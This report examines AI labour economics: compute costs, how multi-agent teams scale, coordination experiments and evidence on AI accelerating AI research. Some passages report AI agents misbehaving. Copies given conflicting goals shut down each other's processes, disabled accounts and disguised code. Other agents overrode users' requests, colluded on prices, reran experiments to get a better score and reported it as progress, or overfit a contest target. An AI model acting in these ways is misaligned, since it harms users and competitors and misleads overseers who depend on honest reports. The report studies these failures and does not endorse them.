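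The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If 1% costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR's figure probably understates human effort, because it leaves out much of the earlier research and general thinking that contributors relied on. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8, because some of its changes were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

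Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly, leaving none for a second copy with the same reach. Extra copies help when there are many trees, such as thousands of separate bugs, but they can't make improvements that are too hard for the first copy.

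This is good evidence about one small contest and six models, but developers have since replaced most of those models. METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with agents might do better than either alone. METR also expects agents to eventually stop falling behind as budgets grow. Then there would be no crossing point to measure, and AI research would be automated by many definitions.

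### The compute objection

Experiments took 70 to 90% of the budget in most runs of METR's test, because the agents had constant access to 32 H100s. The human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks a better setup would waste less, but the test still shows that counts of AI workers leave out the cost of the extra chips AI researchers need to try out their ideas.

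Critics of explosive growth make the same point about whole companies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that a developer that filled its training cluster with copies of its last model would need somewhere else to train the next one. It suggests that AI companies use about 60% of their compute to serve models, and that money from customers has to pay for the rest.

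A developer could turn customers away and use all its chips for its own research, but it would lose the revenue that pays for those chips. Dean expected that in late 2027, a company racing to automate research would use only 6% of its chips to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. Adding more AI researchers would leave them waiting for chips to run experiments on.

OpenAI already has plenty of competing uses for its chips. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the chips assigned to certain training workloads for models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

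Harder work may also need much more inference per worker. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake. It will finish an eight-hour task 43% of the time, so it needs 2.3 attempts on average. If the chance is 50% an hour, it needs 256. Somebody also has to identify which attempt worked. Developers can improve reliability by having a model think for longer or check its own work, but this also uses more tokens. If a job needs 100 times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed, the chips that could run 7 million workers could run only 70,000.

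Finally, buying more chips raises their price. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent chips from xAI, a competitor, possibly at a large premium. In February, OpenAI told investors that it projected a compute bill of about $600 billion, and in July it gave them a projection of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

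So far the two companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. They had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, it will be about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can't grow much faster than chip production. Epoch AI doubts that production could keep up with fourfold annual growth, with industry investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, unless AI had by then greatly sped up the whole economy.

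### Does the falling price answer the objection?

The usual reply is that the same work keeps getting cheaper. Roodman estimates that its cost falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost less than $8 after one year and 59 cents after two. Even if chip prices rose 30%, the task would still be ten times cheaper after a year.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest must come from better training, smaller models, more efficient software and lower profit margins. These changes can continue for a while even if factories cannot make chips any faster.

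The reply is convincing for work that AI can already do, but weaker for a contest between leading developers, who want the newest model. People also want more work done when it gets cheaper. OpenAI tells customers that as models improve, a business can fix a process that once took too much specialist time. Tasks that nobody would have paid $100 for add to the demand for chips once they cost $8.

The reply also covers only the cost of thinking, not an AI worker's other costs, such as experiments. Suppose an AI research project costs $100, with $80 going to experiments, in line with METR's test, and $20 to inference. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper and the experiments cost the same, the total falls to about $82. Agents might need fewer experiments if they learned to design better ones, but a lower price per token would not give them that skill.

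### Who gains from scarce or cheap compute

When chips are scarce, developers that already have them hold an advantage. If competing developers had equally good models, the one with three times as many chips could run three times as many copies, and the others couldn't simply buy enough chips to catch up. A developer with a much better model could most plausibly come to run more copies than its rivals by outbidding them for rented chips, because its copies would earn more per hour.

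But the companies with the leading models have mostly rented their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, though Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. When chips are scarce, cloud companies and chipmakers charge more and so take part of what the copies earn. No developer had most of the world's chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had less than three times as many as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracked, and all five together probably had less than half the world total.

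Long contracts protect a developer from a compute shortage but can leave it overpaying if there is a glut. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its customers have made no matching commitment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and they can leave at any time. Some were already complaining about their bills in June. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes corporate "sticker shock" and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". If compute became much cheaper, a newcomer could rent at the new price while Anthropic was still paying the old one.

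Cheaper compute helps entrants even when it doesn't narrow the leader's advantage in number of AI workers. Suppose a leader has $50 billion to spend and an entrant has $500 million, and that designing a competitive product takes 50,000 worker-years of AI labour at $20,000 each. The project costs $1 billion, so the entrant can't afford it. If the price of AI labour falls 13-fold, the project costs $77 million, and the entrant can afford it six times over. The leader can still run 100 times as many copies, but they produce much less than 100 times the value if they keep duplicating each other's work, as in METR's test.

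## Experiments: how well do teams of copies work together?

Hanson predicted that even copies with identical values could coordinate poorly, and researchers can now test this by giving groups of AI agents a shared job. The results vary widely. In some experiments, 30 copies accomplished little more than one, but in November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

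### Effective team size

A pollster who interviews 30 members of one family learns less than a pollster who interviews 30 strangers, because relatives tend to think alike. The statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for this in 1965. If the answers of any two people in a sample of *N* have a correlation of *ρ*, the sample is worth only

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With no correlation this equals *N*, and with perfect correlation it equals 1.

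Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the correction to teams of AI agents. (Maximilien Ringelmann studied how much effort people lose when they pull a rope in a group.) They let the correlation change with the size of the team, so that *ρ* = *cN*^(−*b*), which gives

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−*b*)).

*N*_eff is the effective team size, the number of independent workers whose combined evidence would equal the team's. The constant *c* sets how closely the agents' answers agree, and *b*, which the paper writes as beta, sets how quickly that agreement weakens as the team grows. If *b* is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*, however many agents join. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team does.

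For a team of 30 agents with *c* = 0.85 and *b* = 0, the denominator is 1 + 0.85 × 29, or 25.65, so the team is worth about 1.2 independent workers. If *c* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.25, the denominator is about 6 and the team is worth about 5 independent workers. With 1,000 agents, the formula would still give about 1.2 for the first team and about 14 for the second, but Bertalanič and Fortuna tested it only up to 30 agents.

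Suppose each worker picks the better of two options 60% of the time. A majority vote among 30 independent workers will be right about 86% of the time, but 30 copies that always agree will be right 60% of the time, the same as one copy.

### Thirty agents debate a question

Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used models with 7 to 32 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. The agents answered hard multiple-choice exam questions, arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered alone, then had two chances to revise. The team's answer was the one most agents gave.

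The conditions differed in what an agent saw before it revised. In the debate condition, it saw its teammates' answers to the same question. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, laid out as though a teammate had written it. In the noise condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions. These are the results for teams of 30 copies of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Questions | Condition | Effective team size | Questions on which all 30 agreed on a wrong answer |
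|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Debate | 1.12 | 30% |
| Exam | Self-correction | 1.21 | 24% |
| Exam | Noise | 1.37 | 14% |
| Word problems | Debate | 1.79 | 26% |
| Word problems | Self-correction | 6.10 | 3% |
| Word problems | Noise | 6.44 | 2% |
| Science | Debate | 1.15 | 48% |
| Science | Self-correction | 1.29 | 35% |
| Science | Noise | 1.76 | 11% |

Debating improved individual answers. In teams of ten working on the word problems, agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 18 times as often as the reverse. But agents that only rechecked their own work improved about as much. Teams of 30 started at about 10% on the word problems and reached 28% with self-correction and 26% with debate, a difference that could be chance. So the improvement came from the second look, and seeing teammates' answers added nothing measurable. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens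 for each effective agent.

The effective size of six on the word problems is less impressive than it looks, because it measures how varied the answers were, and wrong answers can vary too. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how often agents were right or wrong together, the ceiling was about 1.4 or less in every condition.

Their explanation is conformity. When an agent disagrees with the most common answer, each teammate it hears from in a round adds some chance that it will switch to that answer. The amount of agreement then depends on the number of teammates consulted per round multiplied by the number of rounds, so hearing from four teammates in each of two rounds should produce about as much agreement as hearing from two in each of four. The experiments roughly confirmed this. Restricting who talks to whom therefore slows agreement, but more rounds of discussion undo the benefit.

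Mixing different models raised the ceiling in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. Teams made up equally of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a ceiling of 1.9 instead of 1.2 on the exam questions and 2.9 instead of 1.7 on the word problems. But *b* stayed at zero, so there was still a ceiling, even though Bertalanič and Fortuna single out mixing models as the only change they tried that escapes it. A customer that can rent models from several developers still has a small advantage here over a developer that uses only its own.

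More capable models agreed even more closely. Qwen3-8B reasons at length before answering and gets 87% of the exam questions right on its own, but five copies of it were worth only 1.02 independent workers. That much agreement does little harm when the shared answer is usually right, but it means that running the other four copies wastes money.

People seem to be less alike than debating agents. Fitting the same kind of formula to three older studies of human groups gave correlations of 0.02 to 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for the agents. At those correlations, 30 people would be equivalent to between 3 and 19 independent workers, and 30 agents would be equivalent to fewer than two. The comparison is loose because the people were pulling ropes, shouting or mapping a crisis, while the agents were answering exam questions.

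These experiments are close to a worst case for teamwork because every agent did the same job, without tools or a special role, on questions that had one right answer. We would not expect a human team working this way to produce output in proportion to its size either.

### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on multi-step jobs that involve tools. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. The table compares the best and worst team structures with a single agent.

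| Task | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent had to research news and company filings one after another, while a team could research them at the same time. Minecraft planning has no parts that can be done at the same time like this. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although the recipe took a single step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the team used up steps sending messages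 to each other.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, better models will make teams less useful for any given job, though people will also give better models harder jobs. Anthropic has noticed something similar among its customers, and its *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use a team where a single agent would do better.

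Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately, with nobody checking their output, amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. But the share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The study used only 20 problems per combination for the software and command-line tasks, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

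A team's conversations use up part of its fixed budget, and the amount can rise quickly as the team grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had between one and eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn for three rounds, after which the first copy gave the answer. Before writing each message, a copy read all the earlier ones. Four copies write 12 messages, which requires 66 readings of earlier messages, while eight copies write 24 messages, which requires 276. The amount of reading therefore grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

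Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. This happened even when Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length, so longer text was not the cause. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the rise from two copies to four amounts to six more right answers out of 51. The change was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, which lost 27 percentage points in logical reasoning between one copy and eight. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights did not benefit from teamwork.

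Software projects have the same problem with people. Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a project can slow it down. Eight people form 28 pairs who might need to talk, 32 people form 496, and 1,000 form almost half a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) looks for a similar effect with 1 to 32 agents building eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

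Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because the total number of tokens kept rising as agents joined and the test did not measure whether larger teams built better applications. If one agent can build the same shop, eight agents just cost more. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues organised specialised agents around a coordinator. With 1,000 agents, this design would reduce the number of links between them from about half a million to 999. The team completed 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for the coding agent Claude Code, but took about a third longer.

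### A thousand agents on one proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^n + *b*^n = *c*^n when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Turning the proof into code that a computer can check line by line was a much larger job. Anthropic published the first complete version in September 2026, after a researcher and dozens of agents had spent 11 days on it and written about 6 billion tokens.

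*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third of the output tokens and a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed the agents. The lead had instructions to divide up the work, and the helpers had instructions to expect assignments. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

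The agents received 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the September team had already proved. So somebody had done part of the hardest managerial work, deciding how to break up the problem.

Claude's early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. This fits Rohin Shah's suggestion that a plan can be too complicated for workers to follow even if they all want the same thing. The September team solved the problem with a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could ask which pieces were ready to work on, and each piece had its own file so that agents did not overwrite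 each other's work.

Proofs also suit a large team because they take little effort to check. If a helper made a mistake, the proof would fail the computer's check. Nobody had to debate whether a proof was right, and a bad one could not go unnoticed and undermine later work that relied on it.

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives the model's list price as $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At those prices, the run's 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, or $80 per agent. Input tokens would add to this, possibly a lot, because agents reread code and notes as they work. If the team read ten tokens for every one it wrote, the input would cost another $160,000.

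The run shows that 1,000 agents can finish a very large job together, but not that the job needed 1,000. September's team, used as the comparison, had a different model and started without the 47 lemmas. A better test would give 100 agents the same model, lemmas and budget. They might take ten times as long, or finish almost as soon because they spent less effort keeping track of each other. Anthropic tried some runs with 100 agents, but had to stop or restart more than half of them because the single shared machine kept running out of memory, disk space or processing power.

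Even larger teams have worked on mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the field's hardest problems in 88 hours, and outside mathematicians were to review the paper. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total.

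### Building software together

Programs are also fairly easy to check, because developers can run tests on them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a version of the Linux operating system on three kinds of processor. The project cost $20,000.

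The agents worked well together while there were many separate faults to fix. When they moved on to compiling Linux, they all hit the same obstacle, duplicated each other's work and made conflicting changes. AI Engineer recounts that the solution was to compile most of Linux's files with an established compiler and only the rest with the new one. The agents could then trace each failure to particular files and divide up the faults again. Whether a job suits a team therefore depends partly on how the tests are set up.

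Tests do not cover everything a customer wants. A team of agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, built a web browser from scratch. It worked as a proof of concept, but Lin admits in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software".

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) more directly compared agents working together and separately. A team of 45 agents running the model Mythos Preview shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, so the team found three times as many per token. But about half of the team's flaws were in places where the lone agents had not been told to look. In the code that both groups searched, they did about equally well for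 the money.

The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods was worthwhile. The team also built its own tools, and its members specialised in different kinds of flaw, which Hanson expected to be difficult for copies that share a template. However, the model mattered more than the teamwork. A team of 45 agents using another model, Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws. A developer with a better model could therefore beat a rival with several times as many copies of a worse one, at least in this kind of search.

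Teams of agents do worse when their members' work has to fit together. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With two of the older models, teams of 80 proposed around 900 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 teams worked on the same files and still combined most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and every team's game was bad. The newer models' progress suggests that developers can fix some of these problems through training, but collaborating smoothly did not help the agents judge whether their game was fun.

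### Knowledge that only one agent has

Anthropic tested a small version of Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. Groups using Mythos 5, the best model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time.

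Human groups make the same mistake, tending to discuss what everybody already knows. An owner of copies can often avoid it in a way that human groups can't, by giving all the facts to one agent so that no discussion is needed. This works as long as the facts fit into what one agent can read and someone knows which facts matter.

Copies can also work against each other if they have different instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. Each copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies shut down each other's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own code. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5 they eventually agreed to a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The copies had the same weights,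 but their instructions gave them different aims. In a real company, the sales and finance departments could easily give their agents conflicting instructions.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder form of this in four simulated settings where users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped with the shared budget. For food orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running them again did.

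Paliskara and colleagues' results favour central control, but only where one agent can serve everyone. This may give large firms an advantage, because a firm can use the same agent for all its departments. Independent companies would not normally hand their decisions to a shared agent, so they would have to negotiate through separate ones.

### The same mistake in every copy

When 30 copies in an early version of the game experiment started work at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. More than half built either a compiler or a program for drawing realistic light, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

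Such habits are harmless when copies name files but cause problems when they compete for something scarce. Agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity all decided to send requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Suppose a tax office employs 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten will misread it, so about 1% of the affected returns will be wrong. If 1,000 identical copies do the work instead, there is roughly a 99% chance that all the affected returns are right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the office can no longer count on most of its staff being right.

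Copies would also be worse at checking each other's work. Having a second clerk check each return independently would reduce the chance of an undetected error from 1% to 0.01%, but a second copy would probably misread the rule in the same way and approve the return. However, once someone discovers the mistake, the office can correct every copy at once, which is much easier than finding and retraining ten clerks. Copies in real offices would also vary more than in this example, because they would be working from different files and conversations.

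Similarity can also affect competition between owners. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If rival companies rent copies of one model, their customers may benefit less from cheap labour than they normally would in a competitive market.

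### How much work divides into pieces?

Extra copies add little when they all judge the same question, but they add a lot when the work splits into pieces that are easy to check. None of these experiments measures how much of a firm's or government's work is of each kind, but that work can be roughly sorted.

| Kind of work | In a firm | In a government | What extra copies add |
|---|---|---|---|
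| Divides, and is cheap to check | Writing code that has tests, matching invoices to payments | Finding flaws in public software, checking sums on tax forms | A lot, until the pieces run out |
| Divides, but is hard to check | Reviewing contracts, handling complaints | Deciding benefit claims, inspecting building plans | More output, with the same errors repeated |
| One judgement that everything else depends on | Whether to buy a competitor | Whether to go to war | Very little |

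Most working hours probably fall in the first two rows. Large organisations employ thousands of people mainly because they have thousands of separate cases, customers or parts to deal with, and they rarely need that many people to think about a single problem. So the experiments on debating agents do not rule out copies replacing most of a workforce. In government, the middle row may well be the largest, because officials often learn that they have misjudged a claim only when the person who lost appeals.

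The work in the last row takes few hours but can hold up everything else. If a fraction *s* of a project has to be done one step at a time and the rest divides perfectly among *N* copies, the project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N* of the time one copy would need. With *s* at 10%, 1,000 copies finish 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and 10,000 copies just under 10 times as fast. A leader with 10,000 copies would therefore finish only about 1% sooner than a follower with 1,000. With *s* at 1%, the leader would finish about 8% sooner.

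The leader could instead run ten projects at once. That would greatly help a drug company with ten diseases worth working on, or a government with ten times as many claims to process. It would help an AI developer much less if its progress depended on a few decisions about what to try next, because ten teams of the same model would probably choose the same experiments.

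## Industry records: do leading AI companies pull away or do rivals catch up?

An AI developer that uses its own models to build better ones is the closest real case to a runaway winner. It can use each new model before its customers can, it has more chips than almost anyone, and it can use each improved model to help build the next. If AI labour compounds a lead in any industry, it should do so in this one, and rivals should be falling further behind.

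### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than they used to. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably helped to start it.

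METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic thinks its know-how would still help a rival who learned it.

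If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) uses the assessment to estimate that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the old rate, and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require researchers' labour and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour if the chips stay the same, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts today's figure at roughly ten times. Anthropic employees informally report a 12-fold gain.

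The two figures agree surprisingly well, but neither is a measurement of output. Cotra's figure also depends on the weight given to labour. If the rate at which methods improve grew with the cube root of labour instead, tripling that rate would take 27 times the labour.

OpenAI's data show a sharper change, in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The loss is the logarithm of "perplexity", roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.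 If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

AI labour is only one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded, around March 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and a backlog of unused chips could explain the rest. gw doesn't claim to know this, but it is a simpler explanation than a sudden takeoff in AI research. If it is right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out.

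Loss also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in broad capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so researchers can now compare two developers.

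Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

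Something may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may count any help from AI as self-improvement, including help Google was already getting. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend.

Company records of everyday use also suggest that AI still needs a lot of supervision. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that models inside OpenAI and Google can complete 80% of the time. Projections from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 110 for both.

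### Can a model invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested a harder part of the job, coming up with something new and making it work (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 for a new technique for the later stages of training, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

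On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch AI credited it with 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and reported the results as progress. A person would have to check everything an AI researcher like this reported, which would use up some of the time it saves.

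Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, apparently by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it fell short of the original, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The test covered a few models and a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise quickly.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. An agent that can't find a good idea can still write the code, run the experiments and fix the crashes for a researcher who has one. The Decoder reports a stronger claim by Anthropic, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Even this could be consistent with Epoch AI's findings if those few decisions matter most. A developer in this position needs many copies of its AI and also good researchers, whom its rivals can hire too.

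### The lead has changed hands

A speed-up at one company widens its lead only if its rivals don't speed up too. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point about the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, by separating the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and for a while OpenAI was well ahead. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

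Each company doubled its speed once, but the speed-ups did not build on each other. If they had, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did in early 2024. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration came just from moving to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's earlier acceleration. METR's figures are consistent with this view, since the acceleration is only 1.4-fold when every developer's models are included. But METR saw redacted evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and a late start in reinforcement learning doesn't rule out help from AI since then.

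Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite OpenAI's advantage in 2024. Google also fell behind, even though it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) describes staff in July who were burnt out from feeling a step behind. One employee said that the company had neglected coding agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. By October, Google had released Argon, which matched the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one widely used index.

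Access to unreleased models could still make future leads last longer. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that a developer's own researchers learn to use a model before anyone else can, and can run it far more. OpenAI's agents now run for about three workdays per human workday. A rival that later rents the same model doesn't get the habits OpenAI's staff have developed for using it. But making powerful agents safe takes time and compute. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, and it estimated that monitoring agents adds about 20% to the inference compute they use. Mink found no measured lead over rivals in OpenAI's figures.

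### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models are a good test of whether rivals catch up because anyone can download them, so their capabilities are no longer exclusive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first scored at least as high on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

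The lag therefore grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Estimates made on that release day understate how far behind followers usually are.

The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI averages the lag on its capabilities index over 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models on another Artificial Analysis index and counts only the 23 that beat every open model before them. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Epoch AI also estimated the lag in cyber alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

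| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Raschka | Progress index, best open model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
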